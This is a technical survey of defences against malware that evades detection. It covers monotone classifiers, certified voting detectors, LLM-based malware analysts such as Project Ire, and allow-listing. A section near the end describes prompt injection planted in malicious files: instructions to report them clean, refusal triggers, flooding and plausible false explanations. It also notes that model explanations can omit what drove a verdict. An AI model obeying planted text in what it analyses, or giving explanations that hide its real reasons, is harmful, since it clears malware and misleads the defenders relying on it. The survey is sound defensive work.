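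As before, φ(P) is the list of a program's features, f is the model and τ is the threshold. The detector is robust against M if, for every pair of programs with P ≤_M P′:

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

Under this definition, once the detector flags a program, no sequence of allowed changes can make it pass as benign. The definition does not cover changes that make a benign program look malicious, since attackers rarely want that. A detector that flags every program also meets the definition, so the false positive rate still matters.

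### Why adding material cannot fool a monotone detector

A detector is robust against M if allowed changes never lower any feature and the model is monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score.

Suppose the detector flags P, so f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, and an attacker turns P into P′ with allowed changes. By the first condition, every feature of P′ is at least as high as the same feature of P. By the second, f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)). Therefore f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ, and the detector also flags P′.

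For example, take a detector with three features:

- x₁ is the number of sections in the file;
- x₂ is the number of suspicious functions that the program imports;
- x₃ is 1 if the file has no digital signature from a trusted publisher, and 0 if it has one.

The attacker can add sections and imports and can strip off a digital signature, but cannot remove sections or imports or add a signature. The score is 0.05x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.3x₃, where x₁ is the number of sections, x₂ is the number of suspicious imports, and x₃ is 1 if the program is unsigned and 0 if it is signed. The threshold is 0.7. An unsigned malicious program with 4 sections and 3 suspicious imports scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the detector flags it. If the attacker adds 6 sections and 5 suspicious imports, the score rises to 1.6. Removing two of the original imports would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.6, but M does not allow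 that.

The guarantee fails if x₂ is a proportion instead of a count. The model is still monotone, but an attacker can now lower x₂ by adding to the program. Suppose x₂ is the share of the program's imports that are suspicious, with a weight of 1. If 3 of 10 imports are suspicious, the score is again 0.8. If the attacker adds 20 harmless imports, the share falls to 3 in 30 and the score falls to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

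Several standard features have this weakness. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of EMBER's measure of how often each character appears in a file's readable text. An attacker who cannot remove text can still add more, which lowers the share of any character that the new text lacks. Similarly, padding can lower the average randomness of a section's bytes, though not the total.

The three-feature example also shows why monotone detectors tend to be less accurate. A large benign program with 12 sections, 5 suspicious imports and a trusted digital signature scores 1.1, which is a false alarm. An ordinary model might learn that programs with long help texts are usually benign and give them lower scores. A monotone detector cannot do this, because an attacker could add help texts too. It can lower a program's score only for signs of benign software that attackers cannot fake.

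### The converse

Gimenez and colleagues also argue that every robust detector can take a monotone form. Their proof assumes that allowed changes never lower the detector's score, but their definition of robustness covers only the verdict. With a threshold of 0.7, a robust detector's score could fall from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the verdict.

The result does hold for the verdict. Let v(P) be 1 if the robust detector flags P and 0 if it does not. Because the detector is robust, no allowed change can turn v from 1 to 0. So the rule "flag P if v(P) = 1" is a monotone detector whose single feature, v, cannot fall, and it gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

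In principle, designers can use only monotone models without ruling out any robust detector, as long as they can choose the features freely. But this doesn't help them find the right features, because they must already have a robust detector to calculate v.

### The cost in accuracy

To measure the loss of accuracy, Gimenez and colleagues trained several detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs. They tested them on 4,611 benign programs and 55,000 malicious ones from families absent from the training data. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

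The robustness test ran eight attacks on every one of 200 malicious files that each detector had flagged, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks used the detector's output but not its inner workings, which they had no access to. A detector's robustness is the share of the 200 files that it still flagged after all eight attacks.

The researchers tried the thousands of EMBER features and a hand-picked set of 40 whose values are hard to lower without the malware's source code. The 40 include the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs of a removed digital signature.

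| Detector | Features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees with adversarial training | EMBER | 97.6% | about 95% |
| ERDALT | EMBER, combined by a learned layer | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Random forest | EMBER, without features that attacks had lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
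| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |

Boosted trees are decision trees trained one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, while a random forest combines trees trained independently. Making the boosted trees monotone did not make them more robust with EMBER features, because attackers can lower the values of many of those features. With the 40 features, the monotone trees resisted every attack, consistent with the proof, but their AUC was 76.2%, which is far too low for a product. An ordinary random forest with the same 40 features was much more accurate, and the attacks succeeded on only 3 of the 200 files. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from the choice of features.

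ERDALT, which Gimenez and colleagues developed, tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one. The first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer looks for combinations like this sum, which no attack in its training data lowers, and passes them to a monotone neural network.

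This layer is linear, so the effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects. If no single change can lower a combination, no series of changes can either. ERDALT is therefore provably robust if allowed changes can affect the features in only finitely many ways and its designers know all of them. In practice they have only examples of these effects, so the researchers call ERDALT empirically robust.

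ERDALT needs both parts of its design to reach 96.0% robustness. With the first layer alone, robustness was 91.0%, and with the monotone network alone it was 71.5%. Adding adversarial training to ERDALT raised robustness to 100% but lowered the AUC to 85.5%.

By these figures, adversarial training is the better choice for a vendor that cares most about accuracy, since it made boosted trees about as robust as ERDALT without lowering their AUC. In the simplest method, the researchers dropped every feature whose value fell in any of 1,033 evasive examples and trained a random forest on the rest. This beat using the hand-chosen features on both measures.

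However, all the attacks came from the same software package, so methods that learn from evasive examples may do worse against other attacks, as adversarial training did in earlier tests. An attacker with more than 60 seconds might also succeed more often. Because Gimenez and colleagues don't give the false positive rates at which they measured robustness, the detectors may not be strictly comparable.

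### A larger test on newer malware

The loss of accuracy is smaller when the detector has more features. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. Their features described both the files and what the programs did in a sandbox.

They first worked out how an attacker could change each feature, then dropped any that were easy to change in both directions. For example, they dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can move to another server. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

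They also rebuilt some features so that an attacker could change them in only one direction:

- The original data had a separate feature for each packing tool, so switching tools would have lowered one feature and raised another. A single feature now records whether the program is packed.
- A program can import a function when it starts or while it runs, and attackers can easily swap the two methods. The researchers merged them.
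- Anyone can create a digital signature, so only those of trusted publishers count in a program's favour. A trusted publisher had to have signed at least 100 benign programs in the training data and no malicious ones, and also had to pass a manual check.

To imitate real use, Incer and colleagues trained on older scans and tested on the next 40,000, repeating this for five dates. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware with a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They describe this gap of about 13 percentage points as the detection given up for security.

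They then reduced the loss in detection by combining the two detectors and flagging a file if either one flagged it. Both had to use stricter thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate at about 1%. The combination caught 73% of malware. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, and no allowed change can hide those files. An attacker might be able to hide the other 17%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much malware is adapted to the detector. In the worst case, where adapted malware always evades the ordinary detector, the monotone detector alone catches more malware overall than the ordinary one if at least 17% of malware is adapted. The combination catches more than the ordinary detector if only about 3% is adapted. The real share is unknown, but 3% is a low threshold.

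The guarantee does not protect against concept drift. A monotone detector trained on scans up to February 2014 caught 56.7% of the malware that appeared immediately afterwards but only 32.7% four months later. The ordinary detector's rate fell by about as much, from 69.3% to 44.8%.

The proof also depends on the researchers' judgement of what attackers cannot easily do. For instance, they assume that malware has to keep its file operations because it cannot work without them. But they recorded those operations in a sandbox, and malware that detects the sandbox and stays inactive would lower the values of many features at once.

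### Monotone models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft adopted the idea within months, citing the work by Incer and colleagues. It added its first monotone models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018 and had three in use by mid-2019. They run alongside the ordinary models, and a further model combines all the results. Microsoft reported that the monotone models detect less malware overall but catch some that the ordinary ones miss. One monotone model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught.

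This is good evidence that monotone models are practical in a large commercial product. It is weaker evidence that they stop evasion, because Microsoft does not report how much of that malware had been disguised or how many of the blocked files were false positives. The guarantee extends to the final verdict when one detector's alarm is enough, but not if the combining model can overrule a monotone model, and Microsoft does not say whether it can.

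Microsoft's models ignore digital signatures, whereas those of Incer and colleagues treat a trusted one as a sign that a program is benign. Microsoft's choice looks safer, because an attacker who obtains a trusted signature can lower a feature that was supposed never to fall. Microsoft describes attackers who posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and LockerGoga, a ransomware program used against industrial companies in 2019, had a valid digital signature.

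Microsoft also argues that a monotone model would resist the added-text attack on Cylance's product. This follows from the proof, provided the added text cannot lower the value of any feature.

The same principle works for dynamic analysis. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models that read a log of a program's actions, where each new line can raise the probability of malware but never lower it. Harmless activity therefore can't hide a harmful action. Software can also block a program as soon as the probability passes the threshold, because nothing the program does later could bring it back down.

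Designers can easily get the mathematics wrong. An early attempt to make MalConv monotone required the weights in the network's last layer to be non-negative. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that this does not work if the network compares separate outputs for "benign" and "malicious", because added material can raise the benign output more than the malicious one. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *DRSM* that a version of this network was also much less accurate than the original, at 88.4% against 98.6%.

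### Certificates by voting on parts of a file

Monotone detectors need features whose values cannot fall, and these are hard to find in raw bytes. Voting works with almost any model. One form splits the file into chunks, classifies each chunk separately and uses the majority result.

Suppose a malicious file has 12 chunks, and the vote is 10 to 2 for "malicious". Each chunk the attacker alters can move one vote to "benign", so altering four can at most produce a 6 to 6 tie. The detectors described here count ties as malicious, so the attacker needs to alter five.

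In general, the verdict survives changes to Δ chunks if

n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ

where n_m and n_b are the numbers of votes for "malicious" and "benign". A detector can check this for each file and issue a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the limit can alter the verdict. The proof assumes that every altered chunk votes for the attacker, so it holds however clever the attack is. But it doesn't show that the original verdict was correct, and a detector can also issue a certificate for malware that it has wrongly judged benign.

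Saha and colleagues applied this method to MalConv. Their detector, DRSM, reads up to 2 MB of a file and splits it into 4 to 24 chunks. An attacker who overwrites one continuous block of p bytes can affect at most Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 chunks, where w is the chunk size and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra 1 accounts for blocks that start partway through a chunk.

The table gives results for changes that affect at most two chunks. Certified accuracy is the share of test files whose verdict is correct and has a certificate.

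| Number of chunks | Size of each chunk | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% |
| 24 | about 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% |

With more chunks, DRSM can certify more files but makes more mistakes, because each chunk contains less evidence. The largest changed block that the proof covers also shrinks, from 512 KB with 4 chunks to about 85 KB with 24.

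Small files are probably one reason certified accuracy is low. DRSM ignores empty chunks, so a 300 KB file gets only two votes when the chunks are 256 KB. Even if both votes are for "malicious", the lead is too small for a certificate.

In tests, DRSM resisted more attacks than its proof covers. Saha and colleagues ran nine attacks on 200 malicious files. An attack that added data to the end of the file succeeded on 82.5% of files against MalConv, but on only 10% against DRSM with 4 chunks and 7% with 8. DRSM also gave some protection against attacks that move code around throughout the file, which the proof does not cover. However, they did not test an adaptive attacker who tries to alter every chunk, and they acknowledge that such an attack may be feasible.

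### Why large insertions defeat the vote

Inserting bytes can affect more chunks than overwriting the same number. If an attacker inserts 100 bytes near the start of a file, everything after them shifts by 100 bytes, so the later chunks all have different contents and any of their votes could change. Saha and colleagues include insertions in their threat model, but their count of affected chunks is correct only if the other bytes stay where they are.

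Gibert and colleagues dealt with this by padding the header and each section with zeros to fill a whole number of chunks before dividing the file. Content that an attacker adds between sections then gets its own chunks and leaves the others unchanged.

This makes insertions less harmful than overwriting, because they add votes for "benign" without removing any for "malicious". The certificate condition becomes n_m ≥ n_b + Δ. In the example with a vote of 10 to 2, the verdict stays "malicious" if the attacker alters up to four existing chunks, or if they add up to eight new ones. A ninth new chunk could bring the "benign" vote to 11 and change the verdict.

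The researchers tested chunks as small as 512 bytes on files of up to 1 MB. With MalConv, ordinary accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for the undefended network. Certified accuracy depended on the size of the change:

| Size of the change, relative to the original file | Certified accuracy, overwritten content | Certified accuracy, inserted content |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
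| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These results are much stronger than DRSM's, mainly because a small chunk gives the attacker a smaller share of the vote. The detector also caught 85.2% of 500 malicious files under an attack that combined several kinds of additions, while the undefended network caught 33.0%.

But no detector of this kind can certify a file against an insertion as large as the file itself. Even if the detector classifies every original chunk as malicious, the new chunks can match or outnumber them in the vote. Gibert and colleagues confirmed that detection fell sharply when they added this much benign content. An attacker can easily double the size of a file, which probably helps explain the low ranks of most certified detectors in EXE-Bench.

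### Voting on randomly thinned copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) designed RS-Del, a voting method that covers insertions, deletions and replacements anywhere in a file. It makes many copies of the file, randomly deletes most of the bytes in each, and uses MalConv to classify what is left. It needs about a thousand copies to produce a certificate.

The method works because the random deletion usually removes the attacker's changes too. Suppose RS-Del deletes each byte with probability p, and the attacker edits r bytes. The chance that a copy loses all the edited bytes is pʳ, and in that case the edits have no effect on the vote. They can therefore reduce the share of "malicious" votes, μ, by at most 1 − pʳ. The verdict survives if μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, which gives

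r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p

If RS-Del deletes 99.5% of the bytes and 95% of the copies look malicious, the certificate covers changes to 119 bytes. Even if every copy looks malicious, it covers only 138. The median certificate in the experiment covered 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file, so a more accurate model could hardly improve on it. Deleting more bytes raises the limit but leaves the model with less evidence. With 99.9% deleted, the median rose to 688 bytes, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 83.7%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network.

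Huang and colleagues made the detection of malware in particular more robust by flagging a file even when only a minority of the copies look malicious. This raised the median limit for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing overall accuracy. The loss of accuracy was greater on a second dataset, collected from VirusTotal, where accuracy was only 86.9% even with a median limit of 68 bytes.

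A guarantee that covers only small edits can still be useful. When the researchers ran a public set of signature rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so a similarly small edit could defeat most of them. RS-Del's certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. The guarantee is probabilistic, though, because the detector estimates the vote from a random sample of copies.

Gibert and colleagues object that real evasion attacks usually add thousands of bytes, which is a fair criticism of the certificate. RS-Del also did badly against larger attacks in their tests. An attack that added 10,000 bytes reduced its detection rate to 73.8%, below the undefended network's 85.0%. But by their description, they deleted only 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. At 3% deletion, the formula cannot certify robustness to even a one-byte edit, so these tests are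 a poor guide to how well RS-Del works as designed. When Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, RS-Del was more robust than the undefended network against four of them.

### Guarantees and threat models

These designs' guarantees cover different attacks. Twenty scattered edits of two bytes each change only 40 bytes, well within RS-Del's usual limit, but they could reach every chunk of a file that DRSM divides into 12. Overwriting a single 100 KB block far exceeds RS-Del's limit but affects at most two of DRSM's 256 KB chunks. Doubling the file's size defeats both certificates, but it cannot lower a monotone detector's score if it only raises the detector's features.

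Packing is a problem for all three. It rewrites most of the file, which is far more than either voting method can certify. It can also hide a program's imported functions, lowering one of the 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues chose because attackers could not easily reduce them. Incer and colleagues' detector handles packing better because it treats packing as suspicious and also records what the program imports while it runs. But many benign programs are packed, so treating packing as suspicious can cause false alarms.

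A certificate can also be valid for changes that have little to do with real programs. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) applied voting to EMBER features. Their detector makes 50 copies of a file's feature list, sets some groups of features to zero in each copy, adds random noise to some of the others and takes a majority vote. The certificate covers any change to the features up to a distance R, calculated from the noise level and the vote. In their example, R is about 0.23.

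It is hard to work out which programs lie within that distance. One EMBER feature is the file size in bytes. Unless the detector rescales this feature, adding a single byte changes it by 1, more than four times the certified distance. The formula for R also assumes that the detector adds noise to every feature, but this detector adds it to only about a tenth of the features it keeps, so the proof does not hold as it stands.

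The experiment does not make up for this. Giri and colleagues altered malware with a tool that rewrites a program's code, but an ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the altered files, compared with 99.86% for theirs. A large difference appeared only when they also corrupted the feature values at random. With 40% of the feature groups corrupted, the ordinary detector caught 84.1% and theirs caught 99.6%. This shows that their detector tolerates random errors in its input, but an attacker would choose the changes deliberately and have to make them in a working program.

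## Language models as malware analysts

Even a robust detector leaves some files undecided, and human analysts must examine those. To save analysts time, security companies now give part of this work to large language models, AI models that read and write text and program code. A language model can work out what a file's code does and give reasons for its verdict, while a conventional detector computes a score from features or bytes.

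Using a language model to analyse malware could make evasion harder, because malware has to keep its harmful behaviour however its author disguises the file. But the model also reads any text in the file, including text the attacker wrote for the model.

### From file to verdict

A compiled program consists of machine instructions, which are hard to read, so software usually decompiles them first, translating them into something like source code. Scripts don't need this step. The input may also include the program's imported functions and text strings, or a log of what it did in a sandbox. A simple system sends all this to the language model in one request and asks for a verdict. In a more elaborate system, called an agent, the model chooses which analysis tools to run next.

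Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft presented in August 2025, is an agent. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how it works:

1. Automated tools identify the file's type and structure and mark the parts worth examining.
2. Further tools map the paths that the program can take through its code.
3. The language model examines the program's functions one by one, calling decompilers, sandboxes and other tools, and summarises what each function does.
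4. The system adds every result to an evidence log, which people can check later.
5. A validator compares the claims in the report with the log and with statements from human experts.
6. The system completes its report and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

One test file was a program that shuts down anti-virus software. The model correctly identified the code that finds and stops these products, but it mistook another function for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported.

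Such checks matter because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers.

A language model can assist a human analyst or block programs by itself. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Beyond Evasion* (2025) describes a system used in the first way, which flagged three rare threats that the company's staff then verified. An analyst may notice an assistant's mistake, but if the system blocks programs by itself, every false positive stops somebody's legitimate software. Project Ire has come close to blocking programs by itself. Microsoft considered its case against one piece of espionage malware strong enough to justify automatic blocking, and Defender now blocks that file.

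### How accurate they are

Microsoft tested Project Ire on two sets of files. The first contained Windows drivers, which control hardware and run with high privileges. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used to bypass security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The second set contained nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were waiting for expert review.

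| Test files | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | 98% |
| Files that other systems could not classify | 26% | 4% | 89% |

The second test is more informative. Its files were newer than the language models' training data, whereas the models may have seen descriptions of some of the public drivers. The test also shows what Project Ire adds to an existing product, since the other systems had left undecided every malicious file that Project Ire caught.

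The published rates imply that a little over half of these files, about 2,200, were malicious. Project Ire caught about 580 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 benign files. Nearly half of the roughly 3,350 files it did not flag were malicious. An analyst can therefore give considerable weight to an alarm, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a file is safe.

Project Ire's precision would be far lower where malware is rare. At its rates from the driver test, it would catch 83 of the 100 malicious programs in the earlier example of 100,000 files, while the conventional detector would catch 96. Project Ire would also raise about 2,000 false alarms, twice as many as the conventional detector. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but it gives no reason to replace the conventional detector with Project Ire.

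Microsoft said its Defender organisation would use the prototype under the name Binary Analyzer. The project's page, Microsoft's *Project Ire* (2025), lists no later evaluation, although it was updated in June 2026. Neither page describes a test against attackers who tried to mislead the system.

Choi's study, published in October 2026, is an independent evaluation of language models in general, not of Project Ire. It used 1,195 Windows and Linux programs and six models. In the main test, the models received only static evidence, such as file headers, imports and text strings, with no decompiled code and no tools to call. Choi compared two ways of reaching a verdict from the same evidence. In one, the model gave the verdict directly. In the other, it listed claims about the program, and a fixed rule added up a score:

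S = Σ w(c) · m(c)

Here w(c) is the weight for claim c's type, and m(c) is a multiplier for the claim's severity. A claim of suspicious function use has a weight of 2.2, and a severity of 4 out of 5 multiplies this by 1.25, so the claim adds 2.75 to the total. A sign of benign software has a weight of −1.5, so one at medium severity, where the multiplier is 1, lowers the total to 1.25. The rule then compares the total with two thresholds to classify the program as benign, suspicious or malicious.

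The fixed rule makes the verdict easier to inspect, but it was less accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The results could still vary, because a model could produce different claims each time it examined the same file. An attacker could also lower the score by adding convincing signs of benign software, so the score is not monotone.

Storing the claims was still useful because it let Choi apply a revised rule to old results without using the model again, even for two further models that their provider had since withdrawn. A vendor that builds a product on another company's model could also lose access to that model.

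The study compared the language models with fixed detection rules, but not with a trained detector such as decision trees on EMBER features. A vendor therefore can't tell from the results whether a language model would be more accurate than the vendor's existing static model.

### Cost and delay

Microsoft's announcement gives neither the cost nor the time per file. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work. It warned in August 2026 that a very capable model might be expensive, take half an hour to analyse a single log, or fail to produce output in a usable format. Higher reasoning settings did not reliably improve the analysis and sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

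Half an hour is about 220 times as long as OBELISK takes to emulate a program, and about 7,000 times as long as it takes to extract static features. This was an extreme case, and it involved a log rather than a program, so most analyses are presumably much quicker. But even at one minute per file, a vendor would need more than 3,000 analyses running at once, day and night, to examine the 4.5 million new malware files that Microsoft blocks daily, not counting benign files.

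One minute is also the longest that Defender's cloud service will hold a file. A slower analysis usually comes too late for the first user, but it can still protect later ones, as happened with Bad Rabbit. This helps less against attackers who rebuild their malware for each victim.

### Text written for the model

A language model receives its instructions and the file's contents as one sequence of text. ESET's *GuardBreaker* explains that today's models have no reliable boundary between the two. Malware authors can therefore give the model instructions in a comment or another part of the file that never runs.

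Researchers have described four classes of planted text:

- instructions to report the program as harmless;
- refusal triggers, which raise a forbidden subject, such as weapons, so that the model declines to continue;
- flooding, which uses so much filler that the malicious code falls outside what the model can read at once;
- false accounts, which give suspicious code an innocent explanation.

The Hades campaign used the first two. In June 2026, attackers added malware to packages on PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers download code. The malware steals passwords and access keys. SC Media reports that the security company Socket first found 37 malicious files in 19 packages and then another 23 infected package versions. Socket found a likely refusal trigger at the start of the malware's main file. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* cites an analysis by another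 company, StepSecurity, which found that the same part of the file contained instructions to report the package as clean. The text was inside a comment, which the computer skips, according to the analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026).

These accounts show that someone tried to deceive scanners with the text, but none identifies a scanner that it deceived. Socket considered the trick practical against simple systems that consult a language model first, but said that conventional static and behavioural rules still worked. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of publication.

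In September 2026, ESET found another refusal trigger in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. ESET also describes a flooding attempt in a JavaScript package, but does not report that either one worked.

Cisco Talos provides better evidence of an effect. Its report *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) surveys 84 malicious files from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family was FRUITSHELL, and at least four other attackers copied its planted comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. A Talos newsletter, *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026), gives this figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman limits it to the best ones, so the average is probably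 lower. The tests show that planted text can work, but not how often it has worked against a real victim's defences.

False accounts may be more dangerous than instructions. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on 35 malicious programs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified. Blunt instructions changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign, while a plausible false account changed 30. Two other models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, gave less severe and less confident assessments even where their verdicts stayed the same. The sample is small and Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer current. However, the researchers fixed the text in advance and allowed only one attempt per file, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

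### Defences and their evidence

The most common advice is to separate data from instructions by marking everything from the file as untrusted and telling the model to treat it only as evidence. Choi's *MARS* does this, but its accuracy figures don't isolate the effect. In *ALIBI*'s more direct test, a stricter prompt that told the model to verify the file's claims roughly halved the benign verdicts, but 42.9% of the malicious programs still passed. Separation alone cannot solve this problem, because a false account contains no instruction to ignore and the model accepts it as evidence.

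Defenders can also search for the planted text. Fetterman argues that this text is always detectable because it has to be readable, and advises treating language addressed to an analysis system as a warning sign. Searching works well against copied text, as the nine scripts show. It is less certain to work against new wording, and a false account may look like ordinary product documentation. Talos found its 84 files by searching for such language, so we cannot tell from its survey how much a search would miss.

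Zscaler recommends that when a model refuses to analyse a file, the scanner send the file for a further check and never clear it. Attackers then can't get malware cleared by planting text that makes the model refuse, although Zscaler reports no test of this rule. Cisco Talos points out that refusals also give attackers time, because investigations slow down while people step in. Models sometimes refuse without any planted text, so a refusal is a reason to look more closely but not proof of malware. Talos would prefer security teams to control the models' safety filters.

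The best-supported defence is a second method that does not depend on the planted text. In the Hades case, for example, conventional rules still recognised the malware. Choi and colleagues similarly recommend separating facts that a system has verified from claims that the attacker controls. For instance, a product can check a program's digital signature instead of trusting the publisher's name in the file. Asking the same model again is a weaker check because, as Choi warns in *MARS*, two passes over the same evidence may make related errors. Project Ire's validator caught one such error, but Microsoft does not report how often it misses them.

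### Adding a model to an existing product

The damage that planted text can do depends on how the product uses the model's answer. If the model can raise an alarm but cannot clear one, planted text can at worst remove the detections that the model would have added. The product still catches everything it caught without the model, as with EXE-scanner. If the model can also clear files that other detectors have flagged, an attacker who deceives it can get past all of them at once. OBELISK's filter has a similar weakness.

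The evidence therefore supports adding language models to existing detectors, mainly for the small share of files that the faster stages leave undecided. In Microsoft's test on such files, which would otherwise have waited for an analyst, Project Ire found about a quarter of the malware. Because its false positive rate was 4%, a person should still confirm most of its alarms before the product blocks anything.

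Before a language model could replace the existing detectors, a vendor would have to show that it can examine ordinary files quickly and cheaply enough, with a false positive rate below about 0.1%, even while attackers plant text designed to deceive it. Project Ire's published false positive rates are 20 to 40 times that limit, and Microsoft measured them without such attackers.

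## Blocking unapproved programs and isolating the rest

Every detector described so far, including a language model, has to judge whether an unfamiliar program is malicious. The strongest case for replacement is that many computers can do without this judgement. Their owners can list the programs they need and block everything else, a method called allow-listing or application control. New malware is not on the list, so it cannot start, however well it is disguised. If a harmful program is approved, limits on what each program can access reduce the damage.

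In the earlier notation, a detector lets program z run if f(φ(z)) < τ, and an attacker may be able to build many working versions of the malware that meet this condition. An allow-list of hashes lets z run only if h(z) ∈ A, where h(z) is the file's hash and A is the set of approved hashes. Adding benign content to malware changes its hash but does not put the new hash in A. The attacker would need a malicious file with the same hash as an approved one, which is impractical to produce as long as the hash function is sound. Cohen's theorem does not rule out this check, because comparing hashes does not require predicting a program's behaviour.

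*An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) examined malware from two companies between 2017 and early 2018. On average, about 40% of the samples were either undetected or completely new at the time of the attack. An allow-list could block such malware because it blocks any program that has not been approved, whether or not the program is known to be malicious.

### Approval by hash, publisher or path

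The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises the public on computer security, accepts three kinds of approval rule. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the American standards agency NIST, explain their strengths and weaknesses:

| Rule | What it approves | After a software update | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
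| Hash | One exact file | Blocks the new version until somebody approves it | Old versions with known flaws stay approved until somebody removes them |
| Publisher | Files with a particular company's digital signature | Usually still works | May admit old, flawed versions and unwanted products |
| Path | Everything in a particular folder | Usually still works | Anyone who can write to the folder can add malware |

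Hash rules are the most precise but take the most work. If an organisation uses 200 programs and each has a monthly update, staff have to approve 2,400 updates a year, many of them containing several files. Staff have to update publisher rules only when the organisation adopts a new supplier or a supplier changes its signing key. Sedgewick and colleagues consider combining hash and publisher rules the most accurate option, but warn that it can be a heavy burden.

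ASD wants publisher rules to name the product as well as the company, so that approving one program does not approve everything the company makes. In *Why the Information Security Manual (ISM) Control '1471' Isn't Practical for Allowlisting*, Airlock Digital objects that vendors name their products inconsistently, and lists many different product names within Adobe Acrobat alone. Airlock sells allow-listing software, but anyone with a copy of Acrobat can check the list.

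ASD's and NIST's guidance describes much the same process for introducing an allow-list:

1. Staff identify the approved programs, using vendors' data or a scan of a freshly installed computer. A scan of a computer already in use could approve malware that is on it.
2. They write the rules and run them in audit mode, which records unapproved programs but does not block them.
3. They correct the rules and turn on blocking, first on a few computers and then on the rest.
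4. They update the rules as software changes, and check them at least once a year.

Windows includes an allow-listing system, App Control for Business. Microsoft's *Manage approved apps for Windows devices with App Control for Business policy* explains how a company can make its software deployment tool a "managed installer", so that Windows automatically approves whatever the tool installs. ASD's *Windows Defender application control*, a reference design, turns on the managed installer option and uses both publisher and path rules. The option saves a lot of work, but an attacker who takes over the deployment tool can approve malware on every computer it manages.

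Microsoft also offers a one-time scan that approves the programs already in chosen folders. This is convenient on older computers, but it may approve existing malware.

Almost every organisation also needs exceptions, such as for an old program that nobody can sign. ASD (2025) allows them if the organisation adds a compensating control (another measure that gives equivalent protection) and reviews the exception regularly.

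### Code signing and notarisation

Publisher rules depend on code signing. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a signature for each file, and a certificate from a recognised authority links the key to the publisher's name. The operating system can then check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. These checks stop an attacker from altering a legitimate program unnoticed or passing off malware as another company's work, even if no detector recognises the malware, but they do not show that a signed program is harmless.

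Apple adds a check, called notarisation, for Mac programs downloaded from outside its App Store. The developer sends the program to Apple, which scans it automatically and issues an approval. By default, macOS blocks downloaded programs without this approval. Apple can withdraw it later, which stops a malicious program on every Mac that checks for withdrawn approvals.

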